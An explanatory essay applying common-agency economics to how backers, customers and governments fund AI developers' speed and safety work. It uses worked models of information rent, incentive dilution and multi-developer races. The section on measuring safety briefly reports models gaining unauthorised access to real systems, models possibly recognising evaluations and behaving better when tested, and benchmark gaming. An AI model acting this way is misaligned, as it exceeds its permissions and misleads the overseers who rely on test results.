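The principals race because each has to choose which action to pay for without knowing what the other will do. Paying for a single action doesn't cause the race, since a thrifty offer has at most one positive entry, just like a natural one. A donor with slightly more than 2 billion could get the measured pace by committing the money first, while a donor who bid 7 billion for a pause at the same time as the investor bid might get nothing.

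The developer can earn more than this when the principals make their offers in turn. The investor could offer 1 for the measured pace and also 6 for racing, which would force the donor to add 5 for the measured pace. The developer would then earn 6. But the investor gains nothing from the extra offer, and would have to pay the 6 if the donor failed to respond. Prat and Rustichini show that if the principals can talk beforehand, only the payoffs of the thrifty equilibrium are stable.

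Going last is an advantage in the example because the last principal pays nothing. That advantage depends on the developer having no preference of its own. For the safety test that costs the developer 3 and is worth 2 to each customer, the first customer offers 1 and leaves the second to pay the remaining 2. The first customer gains 1 and the second gains nothing, but the developer still runs the test.

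Prat and Rustichini conclude that public offers in turn are less likely to emerge when the agent designs the process, because the agent earns less from them. A developer that runs its own funding round can instead ask for all the bids at once and keep each backer's terms confidential. Signing deals on different dates doesn't solve the problem if later backers can't read the earlier contracts. For example, Amazon blacked out the milestone attached to its $35 billion for OpenAI, so a donor or a government couldn't tell which action it would have to outbid.

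## What the developer knows and its principals do not

The examples so far assume that everyone knows what each plan would cost the developer, but in practice the developer knows this much better than its backers do. Only its staff can judge how much revenue an extra month of testing would lose, or what else the testers could have been doing. A donor who offers to pay for testing may pay far more than the developer needed, and a donor who worries about this will offer less.

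A developer's information rent is the income it keeps because of what it alone knows. Martimort and Stole show that when several principals try to limit this rent at once, each cuts its own offer and ignores the harm to the others. As a result, principals who all want the same thing get less of it than a single principal with the same total stake would.

### One donor and an unknown cost

Suppose a donor values each month of safety testing at $4 billion. Testing for q months costs the developer q²/2 + tq, in billions of dollars. Only the developer knows t. The donor knows that t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

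If t is 0.5, a little more testing costs the developer 0.5 + q per month. Testing is worth continuing until this cost reaches 4, so the efficient amount is 3.5 months. A donor who knew t could ask for 3.5 months and pay only what that testing costs. But if the donor has to take the developer's word for t, a developer whose t is 0.3 can claim it is 0.5, do the same testing for the same payment, and keep an extra 0.2 for each month.

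Suppose the donor asks for one more month of testing from developers whose t lies between 0.50 and 0.51. The developer has a 1% chance of being in this range, so the extra month is worth 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 on average, before the cost of the testing. But a developer with a lower t, which is half of all cases, could now gain another 0.01 by exaggerating its cost. To prevent this, the donor has to pay such a developer 0.01 more, which costs 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 on average. This extra rent uses up an eighth of the benefit, as if a month of testing were worth 3.5 instead of 4, so the donor pays for only 3 months.

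For any distribution of costs, the donor deducts F(t)/f(t) from the value of a month, where F(t) is the chance that the developer's cost is below t and f(t) is the probability density at t. When t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the deduction is t.

### Several principals who want the same thing

Now suppose that n equal principals share the same total value S, so each values a month at S/n. A principal who buys a little more testing pays all of the extra rent itself, so each one deducts the full t from its own smaller stake. The developer tests until the combined offers for a little more testing equal its cost:

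n × (S/n − t) = t + q, which gives q = S − (n + 1)t.

Testing falls to zero once t reaches S/(n + 1). The table shows the results when S is 4 and t is 0.5.

| Principals | Value of a month to each | Each one's value after the deduction | Months of testing | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, if all know t | 4 divided by the number | No deduction | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 6.0 |
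| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here, a single principal's ignorance reduces the joint surplus by only about 2%. With four principals the loss is a third, and with eight it is the whole surplus. Martimort and Stole compare this to a "tragedy of the commons", in which the principals overharvest the developer's rent as fishing boats overharvest a shared stock of fish. If the number of principals grows without limit while S stays fixed, they lose all influence and the developer acts as it would have without them.

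In the earlier examples, more principals usually meant more money for the developer because the principals disagreed. Here they agree, and the developer earns less. With one donor, a developer whose t is 0.5 keeps a rent of 1.25. With four, each offers 0.2q + 0.1q² for q months. Together they pay 2.1 for 1.5 months of testing that cost the developer 1.875, so it keeps only 0.225. The principals are also worse off, since the four gain 3.9 between them from this developer, while one donor would have gained 4.75.

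These figures describe what Martimort and Stole call the maximal equilibrium, in which the principals' payments rise smoothly with the amount of testing. In another equilibrium, two principals might both refuse to pay for anything between 2 and 3 months, so a developer with t just below 0.5 tests for 3 months and one with t just above 0.5 tests for 2. Martimort and Stole show that the developer prefers the maximal equilibrium to others of this kind. They also prove that wherever developers with different costs all choose different amounts of testing, those amounts must match the maximal equilibrium, so the deductions don't depend on picking a convenient equilibrium.

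### A few large backers against many small ones

The deduction depends on what the principals don't know about the developer, and it is the same size for every principal. A large principal still has something to offer after it, but a small one may not. Martimort and Stole prove that if a fixed total stake becomes more concentrated among principals who want more of something, the agent never does less of it, and for some costs it does more. Concentration among principals who want less of it has the opposite effect.

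This could affect the balance between speed and safety. Suppose the developer would test for 5 − t months without any offers, which is 4.5 months if t is 0.5. One large investor loses 3 for each month of delay. Eight smaller principals, perhaps customers or donors, each gain 0.5 from a month of testing, so together they gain 4. If everyone knew t, the developer would test for 4.5 + 4 − 3 = 5.5 months, one month longer than without offers.

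When only the developer knows t, each of the eight deducts 0.5 and offers nothing. The investor worries about overpaying a developer that would have hurried anyway, so it deducts 1 − t, which is also 0.5, and uses the remaining 2.5 to push for speed. The developer tests for only 2 months. The people who want testing have more at stake than the investor, yet the developer tests for less than half as long as it would have with no offers.

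If the eight acted as a single principal, they would push with 3.5 and the developer would again test for 5.5 months. Dividing the investor's stake would also help the eight. Three investors with stakes of 1 each would have only 1.5 left in total after their deductions, so the developer would test for 3 months.

Frontier developers have a few very large backers, while the benefits of avoiding an accident are spread over millions of people. In this model, those people would offer the developer nothing even if they could all make offers for free, because each person's stake is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the developer's costs.

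### How a small leaning becomes a large one

Hidden preferences can also make outcomes more extreme. In an example from Martimort and Stole, a legislator divides a budget between two groups that value money equally. The legislator's private leaning θ is between −1/2 and 1/2, and a positive θ favours the second group. The efficient share for the first group is 1/2 − θ, which is also what the legislator would choose without any offers from the groups. In equilibrium the first group gets 1/2 − 3θ instead. If that figure is below 0 the group gets nothing, and if it is above 1 the group gets the whole budget.

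A legislator who leans towards the second group by 0.1 should give the first group 40% of the budget but gives it 20%. Once the leaning reaches one-sixth in either direction, the favoured group gets the whole budget. If all leanings are equally likely, this happens two-thirds of the time.

The leaning triples because both groups try to avoid wasting money. Each pays readily for favours from legislators already inclined to help it, but offers less to those who are not, because generous offers to them would force it to pay its supporters more too. Investors and donors could similarly turn a developer's slight preference for capability over safety research into a strong one when it divides its computing power between them. In this example, two developers with leanings of only 0.05 in opposite directions would devote 35% and 65% to safety, compared with efficient shares of 45% and 55%. The example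 is deliberately balanced, whereas investors normally have far more to spend than safety donors.

### Rules the developer cannot refuse

In the models so far, the developer could turn down any offer. *A complete characterization of equilibria in an intrinsic common agency screening game* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2018) studies an agent that must accept all its principals' terms or leave the business. Its example is a power company regulated by both an environmental agency and a public-utility commission.

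For equal principals, the maximal equilibrium gives the same amount of testing as before, S − (n + 1)t. But when the developer can't refuse, testing depends only on the total stake and the number of principals, so concentrating the stake no longer increases it. Suppose one principal values a month of testing at 3.8, another values it at 0.2, and t is 0.5. If the developer can refuse, the smaller principal offers nothing, the larger one offers 3.3 for each further month, and the developer tests for 2.8 months. If the developer can't refuse, the smaller principal charges it 0.3 for each further month to recover some of the developer's rent, and the developer tests for only 2.5 months. An agency with a slight interest in safety can therefore do more harm than a small donor, because it can take money away as well as withhold it.

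Principals who can punish the developer can also limit the damage. Martimort and colleagues find that the principals often do best in an equilibrium with a floor, where they severely penalize anything below a set amount. No single principal then gains by paying the developer to do less. With four equal regulators and S = 4, the best floor for them is 2.75 months of testing. A developer whose t is 0.5 would test for 2.75 months instead of 1.5, and only developers with t below 0.25 would test for longer than the floor.

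This is a new argument for a legal minimum of safety testing. Regulators may need one to stop them from undercutting each other, even if they all want more safety. The drawback is that a minimum requires the same testing of every developer above the cut-off, regardless of the developer's costs. Donors can't create a minimum in this way because they can't impose penalties.

### When customers share the cost of safety

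Safety spending can fall short even when the developer has no private information. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models business customers who bear the cost of unsafe AI and can add their own safety training to the provider's. The provider's training makes the model safer for all of them, while a customer's own training helps only that customer.

The provider pays for its safety work before it negotiates its fees, and it recovers only part of the value that the work creates. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* shows that the provider may therefore spend less than the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit. Suppose customers pay a flat subscription and do some training themselves, the provider has enough bargaining power to get half of each gain, and the benefit of its safety data grows with the square root of the amount of data. The provider then collects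 only a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry.

In that case the final products are no less safe, because the customers make up the difference at greater expense. Competition usually leads customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since a customer with a safer product takes sales from its rivals. Safety can fall short when the provider does all the safety work and no customer makes up for what it leaves undone.

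The customers would together be willing to pay the provider for more safety work, but each negotiates its fee alone. This resembles the problem with many small principals, although the remedies differ. These customers already know the provider's costs, so learning more about them wouldn't help. Moving existing legal liability from the customers to the provider wouldn't help either, because the provider would raise its fees to match. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider's safety work, partly by taxing the companies that benefit.

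### Pooling the donors' money

If four equal principals combined into one, a developer whose t is 0.5 would test for 3 months instead of 1.5. Pooling could therefore help safety donors, but the members of a pool can also hide things from one another. *When Olson Meets Dahl* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2017) models two opposed groups whose members privately know how much they care about a policy. Each group appoints a lobbyist and collects money from its members. A member can claim to care very little, pay very little, and still benefit from whatever the lobbyist achieves.

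A lobbying group has to charge members less than a policy is worth to them to get them to report its value honestly, and the group can form only if the gain from lobbying covers these discounts. Lefebvre and Martimort find that such a group spends less on influence and picks a lobbyist whose views are more moderate than its members' average. A pooled safety fund might similarly settle for less testing than its donors want.

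The problem is worst in large groups, where no single member's answer changes the outcome much. A large group can raise only about as much as it would if every member had the lowest possible stake. If donors' stakes range from 0 to 2, with an average of 1, the pool collects almost nothing. If they range from 0.5 to 1.5, the average is the same, but the pool can collect about half of what the testing is worth to them.

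Lefebvre and Martimort conclude that having a known minimum stake matters more than having a small group. A pool of foundations that have all made large, public grants for AI safety should therefore work better than an open appeal, because none of them can plausibly claim indifference. A government avoids the problem by taxing people instead of asking what they would pay.

The backers of speed may also have an advantage here. Lefebvre and Martimort find that a coalition whose members can credibly share information may make free-riding worse among its opponents. A few large companies that know each other's businesses can probably share information credibly more easily than scattered donors can.

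### Disclosure and outside audits

Another remedy is to give the principals more information. If an audit showed that t was between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value in that range equally likely, each principal would deduct only t − 0.4. For a developer whose t is 0.5, the deduction would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. With four principals, the developer would test for 3.1 months instead of 1.5, and with eight, for 2.7 months instead of none.

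All of this improvement comes from ruling out low costs. An audit that showed only that t was below 0.6 would leave the deduction at 0.5, because the principals fear overpaying a developer that could have done the work cheaply. A developer that wants outside money for safety should therefore show that the work is both worthwhile and expensive.

Whether the developer wants an audit depends on how many principals it has. With one principal, an audit that narrowed the range of t to between 0.4 and 0.6 would reduce the developer's rent from 1.25 to 0.33. With four, the same audit would raise the rent from 0.225 to at least 0.285, because the principals would pay for enough extra testing to outweigh the smaller margin on each month. But if the audit revealed t exactly, four principals with the same interests could leave the developer with no rent. A developer with many like-minded principals may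 therefore agree to disclose its costs roughly but not exactly.

The principals also have to decide who pays for the audit. On average, an audit that revealed t exactly would be worth about 2.75 to the four principals together but about 0.69 to each. If it cost 1, all four would gain by sharing the cost, but none would commission it alone. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard finds the same problem among legislators who oversee a government agency. Each can pay to investigate, but the findings leak to the others, so for some audit costs they investigate too little.

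In a related model, *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making* shows that the shortfall becomes more likely as audits become more effective, and that a more effective audit can leave the principals worse off as a group. Presumably, each principal then has more to gain by waiting for another to pay for the audit.

The amount of monitoring may also affect the kind of contract investors choose. According to *Monitoring a Common Agent* (2005), investors who can't coordinate or check each other's monitoring do very little of it and prefer flat, debt-like payments. Investors who can coordinate hold claims more like shares and monitor too much. Anthropic's minimum payments to its cloud suppliers and its fixed-interest notes for Broadcom are flat claims of this sort, though suppliers have many other reasons to want a guaranteed payment.

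Compulsory audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, do not depend on anyone volunteering to pay. But they would reduce the principals' deductions only if the published results showed what safety work costs the developer, and an audit of whether a company follows its own safety rules might not show that. A donor could instead make access to cost records a condition of its grant and share the findings with other donors. That donor would pay for the whole audit, but the others could then afford to offer more.

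## Rewarding safety work that is hard to measure

In the examples about hidden costs, the principals could count the months of testing. But that count doesn't distinguish a developer who spends three months repeating familiar checks from one who spends them searching for failures that nobody has thought of. A principal who wants a real search has to pay for results, such as scores on safety tests or a year without serious incidents, and those depend partly on luck.

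### Hidden effort and separate offers

In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston study payment by results. The agent's hidden action determines how likely each outcome is. Every principal offers a payment for each possible outcome, and the agent cares only about the total.

In equilibrium, the principals together pay the least that would lead the agent to take the action it takes. Any principal can cancel the others' offers and set a new combined payment scheme, so if a cheaper scheme led to the same action, that principal could switch to it and keep the saving. The professors who shared a secretary couldn't cancel each other's offers because they couldn't make negative ones.

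The action itself, however, is often inefficient. Separate offers reliably lead to the action that colluding principals would choose only if those principals would lose nothing by being unable to observe the agent's effort. This happens when the agent already prefers the action that is best for the principals together, has no preference between actions, or doesn't mind risk. An agent that doesn't mind risk can in effect buy the whole project for a fixed price and keep the results, which gives it a full incentive to work hard.

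A risk-averse agent usually works less than colluding principals would want. Each of J principals gets only 1/J of the gain from more effort, but weighs it against the full extra cost of motivating the agent. Bernheim and Whinston prove this for cases where more effort requires riskier pay. They also note that if the agent has only a few possible actions and one is far better than the rest, separate principals can still get that action. A developer's backers might therefore be able to pay for one specific, very valuable safeguard even if they can't get the developer to be more careful in general.

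*Principal-Agent Problem with Common Agency without Communication* (Mastrolia and Ren, 2018) extends the comparison to an agent who works continuously for two principals. Separate and pooled offers again lead to the same effort only if the principals can control that effort directly.

### How noise and the number of principals reduce the reward

Avinash Dixit showed in 1996 that separate principals also give weaker incentives when each pays in proportion to the measured result. Suppose effort e on a task costs the developer ke²/2, and the measured result is e plus random noise with variance v. If the principals pay a combined rate of s per unit of measured result, the uncertainty costs the developer rvs²/2, where r is its risk aversion. The developer increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which gives e = s/k.

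Principal i gains bᵢ from each unit of effort and pays sᵢ of the combined rate. If it raises sᵢ slightly, the developer works harder, and the principal gains bᵢ − sᵢ on each extra unit of effort. But it also has to compensate the developer for the extra risk. (It can recover what it pays for effort the developer would have made anyway by lowering a fixed payment.) It stops raising the rate when

(bᵢ − sᵢ)/k = rvs, which gives sᵢ = bᵢ − rkvs.

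Adding this up over n principals with a total benefit of b gives

s = b/(1 + nrkv).

As with hidden costs, each principal makes the full deduction, here rkvs, from its own stake.

Suppose the developer has two separate tasks, speed and safety, and each unit of effort on either is worth 1 to the principals in total. Speed is easy to measure, with rkv = 0.1, while safety is hard to measure, with rkv = 2. These figures are invented.

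| Equal principals | Reward rate for speed | Reward rate for safety | Speed divided by safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 9.4 |

With perfect measurement, both rates would be 1. None of these principals prefers speed to safety, yet four of them together pay more than six times as much for speed as for safety. Going from one principal to four reduces the joint surplus from speed work by about 5% and from safety work by 44%.

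The number n includes everyone who can tie payments to the measure, even those who gain nothing from the task. Suppose a donor gets the whole benefit of safety and an investor gets none. The combined rate for safety is then 0.20, because the donor pays 0.60 and the investor takes back 0.40 in exchange for giving the developer a fixed payment. This deal in effect insures the developer, which likes the steadier income but has less reason to work on safety. If the donor's contract banned such deals, the rate would rise to 0.33.

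Adding principals can also help safety. An investor who cared only about speed would pay nothing for safety if they were the only principal, so even the diluted 0.20 is an improvement.

### When speed and safety need the same people

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer can do more of one task without doing less of the other. In practice, capability and safety teams compete for researchers and computing power. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom pointed out in 1991 that when tasks compete in this way, rewarding one that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. An employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a flat salary.

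Suppose a developer has 100 researchers. Without any offers, it would put 50 on capability and 50 on safety. Moving m researchers away from this split costs it $100,000 × m², so moving ten costs $10 million. An investor gains $10 million for each researcher on capability, and a donor gains $10 million for each on safety. The even split is efficient because moving a researcher helps one principal exactly as much as it hurts the other, and also costs the developer money.

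If the investor pays only for measured capability and the donor only for measured safety, with the same noise as before, the investor offers $9.1 million per researcher and the donor offers $3.3 million. The developer moves 29 researchers to capability, which leaves 21 on safety. Without the donor's offer, about 5 would remain on safety.

The donor would do better to tie its money to speed. It could offer a grant of $725 million and deduct $10 million for each researcher's worth of measured capability work. The investor would then pay $10 million per researcher, which would cancel the deduction, and the developer would return to the even split. The donor would pay $225 million after deductions, without measuring safety. If the grant were any smaller, the developer would refuse it and take only the investor's money.

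Bernheim and Whinston prove a general version of this result. If the principals' interests are completely opposed and every principal can tie payments to every outcome, they can reach the same outcome acting separately as they would by colluding. But a grant that shrinks as capability grows protects safety only if the two tasks compete. If the developer could hire more safety researchers without cutting capability work, the deductions would slow its capability work without adding anyone to the safety team.

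### How well outsiders can measure safety

A developer's published risk report is one of the few things an outsider could use to judge its safety work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in August 2026 that misalignment, in which models act against their developer's intentions, posed little risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

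This is a serious problem for a principal that rewards results, because a careless developer and a careful one could earn the same reward if the risk is low because the models are limited. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

More access helps, but it doesn't settle every question. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of "very low" risk from models that automate AI research. Anthropic then shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a donor had promised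 to pay Anthropic for staying below that threshold, the two could have disagreed over whether the payment was due.

Developers themselves also have trouble measuring safety. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. A bonus for having few incidents would initially have been based on an undercount, and would have given Anthropic a reason to stop looking.

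Some safety work is much easier to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, for which public benchmarks already exist. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not used. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues contrast such work with problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal.

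In the linear model, if rkv were 0.3 for safety work with a good benchmark, four principals would pay 0.45 for that work and still only 0.11 for other safety work. A developer could respond by working mostly on the failures that already have benchmarks.

Speed can also be hard to measure. Investors can check revenue and release dates, but the pace of research inside a company is largely hidden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A donor who wanted to deduct money for faster capability work might therefore have to rely on cruder measures, such as release dates or computing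 power.

### Where the linear model may not fit

A large developer may not mind risk much. Its shareholders can spread their money over many companies, and a disappointing test score is unlikely to bankrupt it. If r is zero, the formula gives a rate of b for every task, however noisy the measure and however many principals there are. The developer's managers may still dislike risk, especially if their pay or the next funding round depends on the result.

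Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, finds that extra principals can weaken incentives even when the agent doesn't mind risk. In this model, the principals together can't charge the agent money, so they can't use a fixed fee to recover what they pay it. If the cost of effort grows with its square, the combined reward rate is

b/(n + 1).

One principal pays half of the full benefit, and four together pay a fifth. The reduction is the same for speed and safety because noise doesn't enter the formula. So having several principals may weaken a developer's incentives whatever its attitude to risk, but in these two models it shifts the developer's effort towards speed only if the developer dislikes risk.

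Zuo also defends linear payments. Suppose the principals know the average result for each level of effort but not how the results vary around it. Then for any set of contracts they might write, some set of linear contracts, possibly with fixed payments added, gives every principal at least as good a worst case. Real contracts often use thresholds instead, as AMD's warrants for OpenAI do. A threshold can give a strong incentive to a developer close to passing it, but little to one far below or comfortably above it.

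A more serious difficulty is that both models assume the principals know how the average result depends on effort. Running many tests averages out ordinary noise, but repeating a misleading test does not correct it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses this problem. If a developer can raise its score this way more easily than by making its models safer, a higher reward could make matters worse.

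The tasks may also complement each other, since customers will pay for some kinds of safety. Principals might be able to create such a link through their contracts. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a scheme with contingent monitoring. If the agent's dislike of risk falls fast enough as it gets richer, the principals coordinate their incentives and the agent comes to treat its tasks as complements.

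These rates cover only what outsiders pay. A developer whose staff care about safety will do more safety work than the rates alone would produce, although commercial rewards can still pull those staff away from it.

### Better measurement and a single contract

Better measurement helps proportionally more when there are many principals. If rkv for safety fell from 2 to 0.5, a single principal would double its reward rate, from 0.33 to 0.67. Four principals would triple their combined rate, from 0.11 to 0.33, which is what a single principal paid with the worse measure.

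Independent evaluators with permanent access to a developer could reduce the noise. But Cotra argues that it is too early to focus on verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She proposes that evaluators instead investigate open questions about risk and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can judge both the developer and the evaluators.

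Bernheim and Whinston suggest changing who writes the contract. The principals could all pay a risk-neutral intermediary, who alone would pay the agent. Competition among the principals would then do no further damage, because a risk-neutral intermediary responds to their separate offers as efficiently as to a joint one. Alternatively, an outside party could pay the principals in a way that gives them all the same interest in the result. The principals must not pay the agent directly in the first arrangement, nor the outside party in the second.

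Four donors with equal stakes in safety could use such an intermediary to raise the reward rate from 0.11 to 0.33. But they would also have to stop the developer's investors from insuring it against a poor safety score. If even one investor could still insure it, the rate would be only 0.20.

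## Several developers at once: why one racer can be enough

A donor who pays one developer to slow down may gain little if a rival keeps racing. The examples so far had a single developer, but Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a government may deal with every large developer in its country. In *Games Played through Agents*, Prat and Rustichini analyse games in which several principals each make offers to several agents. With one agent, an efficient equilibrium always exists, although principals who bid only for their favourite actions may not reach it. With several agents, there may be no efficient equilibrium.

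### A safety coalition against a racing principal

Suppose two developers can each race or slow down, and neither cares which it does. A safety coalition gains $10 billion if both slow down and nothing if either races. A racing principal, perhaps a government that wants the most capable model soon and doesn't mind who builds it, gains $6 billion if at least one developer races. These figures are again invented.

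| | Both slow down | One races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety coalition | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Racing principal | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Joint surplus | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Slowing both developers is efficient for the parties. If the two developers merged, the coalition could get this outcome by paying 6, the most the racing principal would offer, and would keep 4.

With two separate developers, the racing principal has to win only one of them. If the coalition promises a to developer A and b to developer B for slowing down, the racing principal can hire A for slightly more than a, or B for slightly more than b. To make both attempts unprofitable without paying more than slowing is worth, the coalition needs

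a ≥ 6, b ≥ 6 and a + b ≤ 10.

No pair of payments satisfies all three conditions. Prat and Rustichini call this the opposite interests game and show that all its equilibria are inefficient.

No other fixed set of offers is stable either. If the coalition gave up and offered nothing, the racing principal would cut its offer to almost nothing, and the coalition could then win both developers back cheaply. Each side therefore has to randomize its offers. In one equilibrium that Prat and Rustichini describe, scaled to these figures, the coalition makes both developers the same random offer between 0 and 5. The racing principal picks one developer at random and makes it a random offer in the same range. Both developers slow down about 56% of the time. On average the coalition gains nothing, the racing principal gains 1, and the developers collect 7.25 between them. If racing were worth 8 instead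 of 6, both would slow down only about a third of the time.

With two developers, an efficient equilibrium exists only if racing is worth no more than half of what slowing is worth. If slowing is worth 10 to the coalition and racing is worth 4 to the racing principal, the coalition can get both developers to slow by paying each at least 4 and both together at most 10. The minimum total is 8, compared with 4 for a single developer. A third developer would raise the minimum to 12, which is more than the coalition would gain. With ten developers, a racing principal with slightly more than 1 at stake could prevent an outcome worth 10 to the coalition.

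### Conditional offers, votes and the last word

The coalition might try to save money by promising to pay each developer only if both slow down. Prat and Rustichini prove that such conditions don't restore efficiency in this game. If the coalition promises a developer less than 6, the racing principal can outbid it with a payment that doesn't depend on what the other developer does, and that developer will race. The coalition must therefore still promise each developer at least 6.

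A vote among developers has a similar weakness. Suppose three developers vote on a common speed limit, with the majority's decision binding all three. The coalition would pay exactly two developers, since a third vote would be unnecessary. But then neither side is paying the third developer, so the coalition could stop paying one of the two and buy the third vote for almost nothing. Such offers are therefore unstable, and Prat and Rustichini show that no equilibrium makes the limit certain to pass, even if the coalition has much more at stake than its opponent.

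The order of the offers matters more here than it did with one developer. If the coalition has to commit first, it must promise 6 to each developer, so it gives up and one developer races. If the racing principal commits first, the coalition can match its offers. The racing principal would then have to promise more than 10 in total to win, but a race is worth only 6 to it, so both developers slow down. A regulator who must approve a release after the funding deals are signed has this advantage of moving second. But Prat and Rustichini warn that in some games with several agents, no order of offers leads to an efficient result.

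### How much one slower developer helps

The coalition's problem comes partly from the assumption that a single racer destroys the whole benefit. Suppose instead that the coalition gains 5 for each developer that slows down. If having at least one racer is worth 4 to the other side, the coalition can pay each developer between 4 and 5, and both slow down. If it is worth 6, the efficient outcome for the parties is for one developer to race and the other to slow down, which gives a joint surplus of 11. The parties reach this outcome if each side offers 5 to each developer.

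Prat and Rustichini prove more generally that an efficient equilibrium exists if agents can adjust their actions by degrees and each further step adds no more benefit than the one before. A safety coalition that gains nothing until the last developer slows down violates the second condition.

Two race models from 2026 differ on which case fits AI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable model is ahead of safety research. If two firms start level and one of them races, the risk is the same as if both had raced, so the other firm's restraint does not reduce it.

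In Gan's model, each lab adds its own risk, so restraining even one lab reduces the total. With three racing labs, the illustrative chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts its research to the pace that would be best for the industry, its rivals partly slow down too, and the chance falls to 57%. If the rivals didn't respond, it would fall to about 61%. A rule that slowed all three labs would cut it to 6%. Restraining one of the three labs therefore gives 27% of the full benefit, a little less than its one-third share.

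Whether one racer is enough probably depends on the danger. If the main worry is that a very capable model escapes control, the fastest developer matters most. If the main worry is misuse or accidents with models that several companies already have, each careful company reduces the risk somewhat.

### Two governments and each other's developers

Now suppose there is no safety coalition, and two governments each have a developer at home. Both governments would like a slower pace, but each gains most if only its own developer races.

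| | Both slow down | Only A's developer races | Only B's developer races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 5 | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| Government B | 5 | −4 | 8 | 0 |
| Joint surplus | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If each government can pay only its own developer, both developers race. Government A prefers its developer to race whatever the foreign developer does, because it gets 8 instead of 5 if the foreign developer slows down and 0 instead of −4 if the foreign developer races. The developer has no preference, so a tiny payment is enough to make it race. Government B reasons in the same way, so both governments end up with 0, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

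The governments can avoid a race if each can also pay the other's developer. Suppose each offers 3 to the foreign developer for slowing down and 3 to its own for racing. Both developers slow down, and each government keeps 5 − 3 = 2. To make its own developer race, government A would have to pay that developer slightly more than 3 while still paying 3 to the foreign one, which would leave A with slightly less than 8 − 6 = 2. If A stopped paying the foreign developer, that developer would race and A would be left with −4.

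Payments of 3 are the lowest that work, because each government gains 3 by racing alone. Prat and Rustichini show that higher payments, here up to 9, can also be an equilibrium. If payments exceed 5, both governments would be worse off than in the race, and only the developers would benefit.

Few governments would openly pay a foreign AI company, but they could get the same result if each could threaten to fine the other's developer 3 for racing, perhaps through the developer's sales in its market. Each government would then have to pay its own developer 3 to make it race, and would gain nothing by doing so. Neither government would pay or collect anything, and each would keep 5. An international fund could also replace the cross-payments by offering each developer 3 to slow down, if slowing both were worth at least 6 to the fund.

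### Investors and suppliers with stakes in several developers

An investor who owns part of two developers counts some of the damage that each does to the other. Suppose the figures in the last table are the returns that two developers earn for their owners. Each of two investors owns most of one developer and a share c of the other. If both developers slow down, an investor still gets 5. If only its main developer races, it gets

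8(1 − c) − 4c = 8 − 12c.

At c = 1/4, racing alone is also worth 5, so the investor no longer gains by starting a race. Once c reaches 1/3, the investor has no reason to race even if the other developer is already racing. A 5% stake in the rival, about the size of Amazon's stake in OpenAI, makes little difference because racing alone would still be worth 7.4.

An investor with equal stakes in every developer would want whatever is best for them jointly. In Gan's model, some lab wins the commercial prize at any common speed, so this investor gains nothing from a contest over which lab it is. When the three labs race, they put half of their computing power into capability research and finish the most dangerous period of development in 18 months. At the pace that maximises their joint value, they would put 0.06% of their computing power into that research and take 69 months. By Gan's formula,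 their joint expected value would then be about 3.3 times as high as in the race. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the best common pace would raise their joint value by only about a fifth.

Common ownership could therefore create a large private demand for slower development, but only among investors who believe the risk is high. Those investors would also need some influence over each developer. The large partners' shares in Anthropic mostly carry no votes, so the partners would have to offer it money to slow down.

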